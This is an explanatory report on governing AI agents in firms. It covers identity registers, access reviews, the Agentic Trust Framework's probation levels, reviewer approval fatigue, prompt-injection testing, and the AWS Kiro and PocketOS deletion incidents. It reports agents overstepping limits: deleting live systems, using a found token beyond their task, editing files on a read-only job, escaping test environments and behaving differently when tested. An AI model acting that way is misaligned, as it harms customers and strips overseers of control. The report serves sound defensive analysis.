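The default inactivity policy has fixed deadlines. Once an administrator turns it on, Entra notifies an unused agent's owners after 60 days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The firm thus has a year after the identity is disabled to discover that it still needs the agent. Owners are optional, so some agents have nobody to receive the first notice. The policy allows fallback recipients, and the firm should name them. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, reports that the policy needs no premium license and that firms can exclude seasonal agents. Without an exclusion, an agent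 used only for the annual accounts each January would be disabled before the following January.

The policy is good at clearing out experiments. Simform points out that an abandoned draft keeps its identity until somebody deletes the agent, and that these identities count toward the limit on a firm's directory. That limit, which also covers users and devices, is 50,000 objects by default, or 300,000 for a firm with a verified web domain. If enough drafts pile up, staff can't create new agents.

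But the most worrying orphan is one that still works. Suppose Ruth's agent keeps paying invoices every night after she leaves. It is never inactive, so the policy never applies to it. Reconfirmation or an expiring access package would catch it, if the firm has set them up and lets them take effect.

When a firm retires an agent, it may leave one of the agent's records active. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, checks for what it calls half-decommissioned agents. These are agents whose user account has been disabled but whose agent identity can still obtain tokens and act in applications. Disabling the account removes the agent's mailbox and Teams presence, so an employee who sees only Teams would think the agent was gone. Disabling the identity stops it from obtaining new tokens, but tokens it already holds are a separate problem. KBY adds that deleting a Copilot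 Studio agent also deletes its identity, so the firm should export the audit trail first.

### Access reviews at scale

Microsoft lists access reviews among its controls for agents. Reviewing one agent's permissions is manageable, but a large firm may have many thousands of agents. Simform cites Microsoft's figure of nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies two months after Agent 365's launch, an average of at least 400 per company.

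If a firm has 2,000 agents with five permissions each, a full review requires 10,000 decisions, or about 83 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Most permissions will look harmless. Reviewers know that removing the wrong one could break something the same day, while leaving a needless one will probably cause no trouble that quarter. It is easier to approve everything, and the completed review will look the same as a careful one.

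A newer feature, also in preview, lets reviewers approve or deny an access package as a single item. If each of the 2,000 agents has one package, the review takes about 17 hours. Denying a package removes everything the agent got through it, so a reviewer who objects to one permission out of five may approve all five to keep the agent running. Smaller packages would make that less likely but would require more decisions.

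The firm could also review each blueprint once, and then check only the extra permissions that individual agents have. This would suit agents better than a staff review does, since hundreds of them may be identical, unlike employees. The firm could test its reviewers, much as BNY could, by planting a few dummy agents with permissions that no agent should have.

### Agents outside the register

These controls don't apply to agents that aren't recorded in Entra. Copilot Studio agents from before May 2026 may still use an older kind of application account, according to KBY, though Microsoft has begun to migrate them. Simform adds that Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, doesn't use Agent IDs. A developer can also write an agent on a laptop and connect it to the company's systems with an API key, without using any Microsoft product.

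Microsoft is trying to bring in more of these agents. At its November 2026 conference it announced tools for discovering agents on employees' machines. It is also extending Agent IDs to agents from eleven outside platforms, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to finish the rollout in December. A firm can use the discovery tools to learn that an agent exists, but somebody still has to find out who wanted it and why. Until then, the employee whose laptop it runs on is a reasonable guess for a sponsor.

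An Agent ID doesn't bring every action under Entra's rules, either. Conditional Access, which decides whether Entra grants a sign-in, doesn't cover access by API key. Rules aimed at agent identities also don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra then evaluates the user instead, according to Daily.Entra.News. If a firm blocks its invoice agent with such a rule, the agent may still work whenever an employee asks it for something. For delegation, the firm therefore has to write rules for both the agent and the user.

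Strict controls can make the register less complete. Microsoft warns that blocking all agent identities may push teams toward application accounts that are harder to see. A team with a deadline will use whatever works, which is often an old application account with a long-lived password. Registration has to be quicker than this workaround, which is a reason to issue identities automatically and require slow approval only for sensitive access.

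### How many firms keep such records

Microsoft's figure of 50 million is the largest for registered agents, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting a large number because it sells Agent 365. The figure counts agents rather than firms and comes with no estimate of how many agents remain unregistered. Because Microsoft's own tools now create identities automatically, the total is weak evidence that anyone is supervising the agents.

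In the survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only about a fifth of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures are closer to what a firm needs to know, but they measure how agents sign in. An organization can give every agent its own identity and still list sponsors who left last year, or have reviewers who approve everything.

Simform cites a 2026 survey by McKinsey, which also advises companies on AI, in which 40% of organizations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, as were 22% of smaller ones. Many of these firms probably already have trouble managing their employees' access. Microsoft quotes a practitioner as saying, "If you're not doing it for humans today, you're going to struggle with agents." The quote helps Microsoft sell Entra, but the way Entra works supports it, because a blank manager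 field in the HR data can leave an agent without a sponsor.

### A shared standard for agent accounts

Entra's records are most useful inside Microsoft's own products, but an invoice agent may also have accounts in a supplier database and a payment service that other companies run. For employees, many firms manage such outside accounts through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), an open standard that lets a central directory create, update and disable accounts in other companies' applications. When Dana leaves, the directory can disable her account in each connected application, so nobody has to remember to close each one.

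A draft extension to SCIM would add agents as a record type alongside users and groups. Microsoft's current approach relies on connections to particular platforms, whereas a common format would let any directory manage agents in any application that supports it. This would help most with decommissioning, where a forgotten account in a second system can leave an agent active. It would do little about Ruth's colleague, who changed the agent's job in June by editing a paragraph of text, because SCIM passes on changes to an account and that edit didn't change the account.

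## The Agentic Trust Framework: a probation period for agents

An identity register such as Entra can show who is responsible for an agent, but someone still has to decide how much the agent may do without approval. Employers often use a probation period to decide this for new staff. In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released a similar scheme for agents, the Agentic Trust Framework. An agent may at first only read and report, and it gains authority by building a good record.

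Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework, runs MassiveScale.AI, which sells training and help with adopting it. The framework's four levels are called Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) explains that it uses job titles because employees earn responsibility by showing competence and agents should pass through similar gates. That comparison holds only if an agent's record predicts its future behavior well.

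### Four levels of authority

Suppose the manufacturer puts a new invoice agent through the scheme. As an Intern, the agent reads invoices and purchase orders and flags mismatches, but can't change a record or send an email. After at least two weeks it can become a Junior, which prepares each payment, gives its reasons and waits for a person to approve it. After at least four more weeks it can become a Senior, which makes approved types of payment itself, within set limits, and notifies the finance team afterwards. After at least eight more weeks, or 14 in total, it can become a Principal, which runs its own area of work and refers only unusual cases to people.

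The step from Junior to Senior matters most, because after it a person no longer checks payments before they go out. A notice that arrives a minute after a bad payment helps only if the bank can still recall the money.

The agent's permissions also have to enforce the levels. RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026) describes a test in which three coding agents checked the same web application against 118 data protection requirements. RuleMesh meant the job to be read-only, but two of the agents edited source files. One run on one application can't show how often this happens, and RuleMesh sells compliance data for such agents. Still, the result is a good reason to give an Intern read-only credentials rather than rely only on an instruction not to edit files.

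Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a similar design that makes this kind of limit hard to get around. In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, every new agent starts in a tier called Probation. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks any tool that writes, executes or deletes, and leaves it off the list given to the model. The gateway applies fixed rules, so it still blocks these tools if a malicious line in an invoice misleads the model.

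### Five gates for each promotion

An agent has to pass five gates for every promotion: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. The table gives the main requirements.

| Requirement | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the level below | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | None set | Over 95% | Over 99% |
| Availability | Over 99% | Over 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
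| Security checks | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Those plus a penetration test | Those plus adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholder approval | Those plus a calculation of financial return | Same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents, with causes analyzed and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
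| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | Those plus the security team | Those plus the risk committee |

An agent must pass every gate, so high accuracy can't make up for a critical incident. AWS instead combines five measures into a score out of 100, but it also sets a separate minimum for safety, so an agent can't offset dangerous behavior by being fast and accurate.

The security checks come in a questionable order. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make an agent misbehave, is compulsory only for promotion to Principal, yet a Senior agent already acts without prior approval. An invoice agent is exposed to prompt injection because it reads documents from outsiders all day. According to RuleMesh, the framework requires protection against such attacks from Junior upwards, but a firm can install a filter without testing whether it works. The manufacturer should run the adversarial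 tests before it lets the agent pay anyone.

The accuracy requirement for Senior is also ambiguous. The alliance calls it accuracy in its table of gates, but in its description of the Junior level calls it the rate at which people accept the agent's recommendations. A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation, so the two numbers may differ a good deal.

The alliance gives one example from practice, which uses the acceptance rate as its measure. After an automated process with too many permissions caused a near miss, the IT operations team of an unnamed healthcare organization started an agent as an Intern and promoted it to Junior two weeks later. Reviewers then approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. This is an anecdote, with no count of recommendations and no outside check. It also ends at the Junior level, where a person still approved every action, so it can't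 show whether the scheme is safe at the levels where agents act alone.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

The alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level. BNY has to guard against the same fading attention in its reviewers. The best figures on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention.

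Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an accounts clerk would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even reviewers who caught three times as many commands as these testers did would have missed more than half.

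If the manufacturer's reviewers approve 97% of whatever they see, almost any agent will meet the 95% threshold and qualify for Senior in four weeks. AWS's design has the same weakness, because it lowers an agent's safety score when operators reject its proposals, and an operator who approves everything will never lower the score. A firm can guard against this by planting wrong recommendations, as BNY could do with its payment repairs, and ignoring approvals from reviewers who miss too many of them.

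It could also ask people for fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan gives the reader something to disagree with. The invoice agent could submit one payment run a day, with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top. The clerk would probably read that more carefully than 200 separate requests.

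Many users promote their agents informally. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is close to the move from Junior to Senior without the framework's gates.

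Some of that trust is reasonable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and that experts' sessions succeeded more often. Other users may be tired of being asked for permission. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A firm that wants a formal probation period has to lock these settings so that employees can't promote an agent by clicking "don't ask again".

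### What eight clean weeks can prove

An agent that takes 200 actions a day, seven days a week, takes 11,200 in the eight weeks before it can become a Principal. Even if the reviewers are careful and the records are accurate, about 112 of those actions can be wrong at 99% accuracy. Most errors will be small, such as an invoice filed under the wrong month, but the requirement of no critical incidents has to guard against the serious ones.

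An agent with a clean record could still have a surprisingly high rate of critical incidents. Let p be the chance that any one action causes an incident, and assume that the actions are independent. The chance of no incidents in n actions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%, because a clean record would be even less likely if p were higher. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

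With 11,200 clean actions, the bound is 3/11,200, or about one critical incident in 3,700 actions. The agent's true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the manufacturer can't tell that from the trial. At the bound, an agent that still takes 200 actions a day would cause a critical incident about every 19 days. If the manufacturer promotes the agent and runs 50 copies, together they would take 10,000 actions a day and, at the bound, cause about 2.7 critical incidents a day.

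Few finance directors would accept that. The firm would need about 11 million clean actions to show with the same confidence that the copies would cause no more than one critical incident a year, and one agent would take 150 years to complete them at the trial's pace.

The framework sets its minimum periods in weeks, but the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of actions. An agent that handles five unusual contracts a day completes 280 actions in eight weeks, and if it makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. AWS counts actions instead, but scores only the latest 50. An agent working around the clock at 200 actions a day completes 50 in six hours, and if all 50 are clean, the bound is about 6%. A firm should require both a minimum period and a minimum number of actions, since some problems appear only at the end of a quarter or a year, however many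 invoices the agent has processed.

The incident count may also be too low. If the agent pays a fraudster in week seven, the firm may find out only when the real supplier asks for its money a month later. At the Junior level, the count leaves out every bad payment that a reviewer stopped. Those payments should count against the agent, because no reviewer will stop such payments at the next level.

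### Demotion and starting again

Under the alliance's rule, any significant incident triggers a Principal's automatic demotion. According to RuleMesh's more detailed summary of the framework, an agent returns to Intern after one critical incident, whatever level it has reached, and drops one level after three minor ones within the same evaluation period. If the firm changes the underlying model, the evaluation starts again.

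Slow promotion and fast demotion are sensible, because demoting a good agent wastes some staff time, while leaving a bad one in place can do much more harm. But a fixed limit of three minor incidents conflicts with an accuracy requirement that permits 112 errors. If every error counted as a minor incident, an agent that met the requirement could lose a level on its second day. If the firm counted minor incidents across all 50 copies, a limit of three in eight weeks would allow roughly one per 187,000 actions, which hardly any agent would achieve. The manufacturer should decide before the trial which errors count, and set the limit as a rate.

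The framework gives each running instance of an agent its own identifier, which helps with tracing actions. But demotion should apply to all identical copies of an agent. If one of 50 copies pays a forged invoice, the other 49 would probably pay it too, so all 50 should go back to Intern at once.

Microsoft has built an open-source toolkit that implements the framework. The company's self-assessment, *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), counts 18 of the 25 requirements as fully met and seven as partly met. One gap concerns demotion. The toolkit has several ways to limit an agent but no single controller to coordinate them, so an agent could lose its standing under one and keep its capabilities under another.

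Woodruff (2026) reports in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* that 11 agents running under the toolkit generated more than 7,000 governance decisions in 11 days. That is about 58 per agent per day, which shows that the software can keep up with a modest workload. It provides little evidence about probation, since 11 days is shorter than the minimum time as an Intern. Neither Woodruff nor the alliance reports how often promoted agents later cause incidents.

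The framework is still developing. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which builds the framework into wider guidance on agents, for open peer review. MassiveScale.AI's certification program still has only a waiting list, according to *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework*, a critique by Carrington, the founder of the identity company Attribit-ID.

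Resetting the record when the model changes is right, but the manufacturer needs a similar rule for the agent's other parts. Otherwise, Ruth's colleague could give a Senior agent a new job by editing its instructions. AWS's design covers this case by running the new version through a set of tests after any change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions. A single unauthorized tool call in a test with hostile input blocks the new version's release.

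### When a good record stops applying

The calculation also assumes that later work resembles the work in the trial. This is a fair assumption for an unchanged agent that matches the same suppliers' invoices to the same kind of order, and its record deserves more weight than Dana's would after three months. The assumption is much weaker when the task changes. For example, eleven thousand correct matches are almost no evidence of whether the agent can tell a real change of bank details from a fraudulent one.

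The risk can grow even if nobody changes the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its changes. The model, tools and software are identical in both phases, but the agent's next action has much larger consequences. The same happens when the invoice agent goes from drafting payments to sending them.

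An agent's good record also becomes less informative when the firm widens its access. If the firm has capped payments at €500, the record contains no error worth more than €500. Raising the cap to €10,000 multiplies the possible loss per payment by 20, even if the error rate stays the same.

The assumption fails completely when input is hostile, because an attacker will look for the invoice that the trial didn't include. If nobody attacked the agent in those eight weeks, its clean record isn't evidence that it can resist an attack. Once an attacker finds wording that works, he can use it every day. Carrington adds that monitoring behavior detects an attack only after the agent has acted. He would restrict the network so the agent can reach other systems only through a proxy it can't alter. His company promotes that design, but the criticism applies whichever remedy a firm chooses.

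When copies of an agent share a fault, the number of actions overstates the number of independent trials. Suppose the 11,200 invoices came from 40 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or misreads it every time. The firm then has only 40 trials for predicting how the agent will handle a new supplier, and the upper bound on the chance that it misreads a new layout is about 7%. Running 50 copies on the same suppliers would produce 560,000 actions without changing that bound.

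Carrington points out that a Principal agent could also launch dozens of short-lived helper agents that nobody has graded. AWS handles this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so a helper in Probation can't write to the supplier file on behalf of an Autonomous agent.

Zhang and Zhang propose a more general safeguard. When a person grants an agent authority, the grant sets a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent starts with some or all of this authority. It can lose authority at any time and gain more by meeting stated conditions, but the system removes anything above the ceiling from every proposed increase. The grant also lists the changes that leave it in force, such as a minor update to the agent's memory. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent is requesting only a small action.

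The proof that the ceiling holds rests on three limits: an action's effects must fall within what the agent requested, the request within the agent's current authority, and that authority within the ceiling. This works only if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every relevant action and has accurate information about what each request can do. A payment tool that also updates bank details without disclosing it would break the guarantee. The proof also doesn't show that an action is wise, since the agent can still pay the wrong supplier within its limits.

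For the invoice agent, the ceiling might be payments of up to €10,000 to existing suppliers, with no power to edit bank details. A good record could raise its active limit from €500 to €2,000 and eventually to €10,000, but only a new grant issued by a person could let it change an account number. The framework lets agents at the Principal level negotiate their boundaries "within policy" and request temporary increases in privilege, so a firm that uses this level should write such a ceiling into the policy.

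### Testing beyond the trial period

The best way for a firm to tighten the bound above is to test the agent on past work as well as live work. Suppose the manufacturer has kept five years of invoices at 200 a day, or 365,000. If each takes ten seconds, 100 copies of the agent could process them all in about ten hours, without making any payments. If none of the results would have caused a critical incident, the bound falls to about one incident in 122,000 actions. At 10,000 actions a day, that would still allow a critical incident every 12 days, compared with 2.7 a day before.

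Simulation can add cases that the archive lacks. At the same speed, the 100 copies would process 11 million invented invoices in under two weeks. Producing 11 million that differ in ways that matter, each with a known correct answer, would be much harder. Ready-made tests may not supply these cases. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, judges existing agent benchmarks unsuitable for decisions about real deployment and proposes a prototype scale of maturity levels to guide them.

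Replay and simulation are particularly useful for testing against prompt injection, which may never occur during a quiet trial. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the automated check. Treating all 720 as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate, but ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker could tune new ones against the current models.

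The test results still differed between products. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A firm choosing a model for its invoice agent would learn more from that comparison than from watching the agent process ordinary invoices for several weeks.

Models can behave differently when they recognize a test, so a perfect score in simulation may overstate how well an agent will behave in real use. Companies also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments, and the software vendor Domino concludes that a test environment must contain the agent regardless of the evaluation results.

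AWS therefore keeps testing after release by mixing a small share of invented cases into the agent's real work. The system checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order, and keeps the results out of the production figures. For the invoice agent, these cases could include a supplier that doesn't exist or a sudden change of bank account, with the payment tool set to stop before any money moves. The manufacturer can add new cases for as long as the agent is in use, even after its promotion to Principal.

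## Two incidents in which access limits failed: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

A probation scheme restricts an agent only if the agent has no other way to get access. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS worked under an engineer's permissions, and some customers in China reportedly lost Cost Explorer for 13 hours. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found a token in a file and used it to delete the company's live database. Both agents used valid credentials, so neither had to break in.

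### The Cost Explorer interruption

AWS customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, databases and settings that an application runs on.

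Engineers often delete and recreate test environments, because rebuilding from a template can be quicker than finding out what went wrong. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from such templates. Rebuilding a test system might take a few minutes of an engineer's time, but deleting a live one leaves customers without service until the new environment works.

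Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session. Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

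The newspaper reported a second incident, involving Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon told reporters that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, but its published reply calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two denials differ slightly, and Amazon has released no incident report that would settle the matter.

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December event differ less than Amazon's tone suggests. Both accept that an engineer was using Kiro and that the engineer's role allowed too much. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Neither account is ideal, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. Most likely Kiro chose to delete the environment and the engineer's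 role allowed it to.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The role's permissions did allow that, since AWS would have accepted the same command from a person. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. AWS similarly explains in its own security guidance that developers' broad permissions rely on human judgement as a safeguard, and that an agent inheriting them works without it, at machine speed.

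### An agent with an engineer's role

Suppose an engineer called Priya has worked at a cloud company for six years. She started with access to test systems, and her managers gradually trusted her with live ones. When she starts a coding agent on her laptop, it sends requests with her credentials. The cloud service checks each request against her role and allows it, so the agent has a senior engineer's authority on its first day.

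The Agentic Trust Framework would have started this agent as an Intern with read-only access. But a firm can apply those levels only to permissions it grants to the agent itself, and here it has granted none. Nobody approved the agent's access, and an access review would list only Priya's role, which may be reasonable for her. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions.

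By default, Kiro requires authorization before taking any action, but users can configure which actions it may take without approval. One AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that somebody had turned off the approval requirement or was approving actions without much thought. Even when approval is required, it comes from the engineer whose role the agent is using, so no second person reviews the action.

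The number of borrowed roles can grow quickly. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. At a company with 10,000 engineers that meets such a goal, 8,000 of them may be lending their permissions to an agent each week. Any role that was slightly too broad for a careful engineer then becomes a more serious problem.

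### What the log records

An agent that uses only Priya's identity is impersonating her, even though she started it herself and nobody meant to deceive anyone. Wherever it has her rights, it is "indistinguishable" from her, according to *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another.

Delegation keeps the two apart, usually through a composite token, which names both the person who granted the authority and the party using it. If the agent passes work to a helper agent, the token can record that handover as well. Suppose Priya's agent deletes a live environment at 14:02. The log might contain the following:

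| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose authority applies | Priya | Priya |
| Party that made the request | Priya | Coding agent 17 |
| Action | Delete environment, 14:02 | Delete environment, 14:02 |
| What an investigator can conclude | Somebody or something used Priya's credentials | Agent 17 made the request on Priya's authority |
| How to stop a repeat | Restrict Priya | Restrict the agent and leave Priya's access alone |

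With the impersonation log, the firm has to ask Priya what happened and hope she remembers which commands she typed herself. It also can't count how often agents cause incidents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a company can only compare mistake rates with and without those tools if its records distinguish agents from people.

Delegation alone doesn't limit what an agent can do. A composite token can carry every permission Priya has, and an impersonation token can be limited to a few permissions or a few minutes, as Jones and colleagues note. If a firm switches to delegation and changes nothing else, agent 17 can still delete the environment, though the firm will have a clear record that the agent did it.

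The agent's identity becomes more useful when an access rule can refer to it. AWS now marks requests that arrive through the servers it manages for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Callers can't forge this mark. A customer can write a rule that refuses any deletion request that has the mark, so Priya can still delete a file by hand but her agent can't delete it through the server.

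This design has a gap because a coding agent often has a terminal, where it can run the same commands as Priya. AWS acknowledges that a request sent this way bypasses the agent server and arrives without the mark. The rule then treats the agent as Priya. To close the gap, the firm has to give the agent a separate role that cannot delete and keep Priya's credentials out of its reach.

Records of delegation may also get lost between companies. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing specifications provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. An agent clearly labelled in its employer's log could therefore appear as an ordinary user at a supplier.

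### Amazon's peer-review rule

After the interruption, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Financial Times had reported that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The new rule therefore seems to extend an existing practice to cases it had not covered.

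The rule's value depends on what the peer reviews. If a colleague approves Priya's access to production for the afternoon and her agent then deletes the environment, the colleague never reviewed the deletion. If the colleague has to approve the change itself, they would probably object to a plan to delete and recreate a live environment. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

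Quinn objects that reviews require people to do them, and Amazon has been laying people off. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. The cuts make it more tempting to hurry, but they don't prove that AWS lacks engineers to do the reviews, because many of the jobs were in middle management.

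Leaving the review to each developer's discretion would be worse. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. 96% said they did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared record). A firm that wants a second approval has to set up its systems to block changes that lack one.

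An agent can also cause trouble without any access to production. In March 2026, after a series of outages on its retail site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer following bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer had legitimate access and made the change. No limit on the agent's permissions would have helped, though a reviewer who knew the wiki was outdated might have.

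Amazon denied reports that it had responded to the retail outages by requiring new approvals for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon has confirmed the production rule at AWS, which is a separate measure.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it lost its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published a detailed account the next day. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, this is what happened:

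1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
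4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identification number.

The volume held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole process took nine seconds. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too. The most recent backup it could restore was three months old.

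The following morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, though the payment company was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data.

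Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Crane posted on Monday that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS recovered everything. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, which probably made the recovery possible. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so PocketOS had no reason to believe all weekend that its data still existed.

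Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, like the rationales in BNY's logs. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway published the same command.

The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the database with a web request to Railway, so a model could have obeyed the rule's exact wording and still done the same. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that the firm has to enforce its limits in the systems the agent calls.

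### Why a domain token could delete a database

Railway accepted the request because the token was a bearer token, which, like an API key, works for whoever presents it. Jones and colleagues explain that the holder needs no other proof of eligibility. Railway's system could check that the token was genuine and allowed volume deletion, but it could not detect that PocketOS had created the token for domains or that the agent's task concerned staging.

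Those facts were in PocketOS's plans and the agent's instructions, not in the request. The agent's task didn't limit what it was able to do. That depended on the token's scope, the set of systems and actions the token covered. If the token had covered only web domains, the same mistaken plan would have ended in an error message.

Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have prevented this. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered several scopes. An account token reaches everything in a customer's account, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project and can be limited to a single environment. Outside applications can also use OAuth, where the user approves each permission. PocketOS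 had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different limits. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act. Crane also wanted to restrict which actions it could take. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, a token for the production environment might still have allowed the program to delete the volume there. That job needed a token that could only edit domains.

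An access review would have had trouble finding the problem, because PocketOS had not issued the domain token to the agent and the token would not have appeared under the agent's own account. An agent's access includes everything its employer has granted it and everything that any credential within its reach allows. On a developer's laptop, those credentials may include old test keys, a colleague's token in a shared folder and passwords in configuration files. The firm therefore has to search the machine as well as the directory.

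### Employees and unlocked doors

Suppose Dana, the accounts clerk, can't open a supplier's record and finds a colleague's password on a note under the keyboard. She could use it, but she will probably ask for help instead, because she knows the colleague didn't mean to give her access and that she could lose her job for using the password. Firms rely on this restraint more than they realize. They leave storerooms unlocked and shared folders open, usually without harm.

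The PocketOS agent treated the token as a means of finishing its task. Nobody had told it to look for credentials or that this token was for domains only. Some employees would also use a password they found, and a single incident can't show how often agents do this. But a firm can talk to an employee who does it once, whereas every copy of an agent may share the tendency, and the firm may not find out until one copy comes across a powerful token.

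In the Cost Explorer case, Kiro didn't have to search for a credential because the engineer had already lent it one. The deletion was within its permissions, so asking it to stay within them would not have prevented the interruption. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, used access that its user had not intended to give it. Both agents reportedly chose a drastic repair when a person would probably have stopped to ask.

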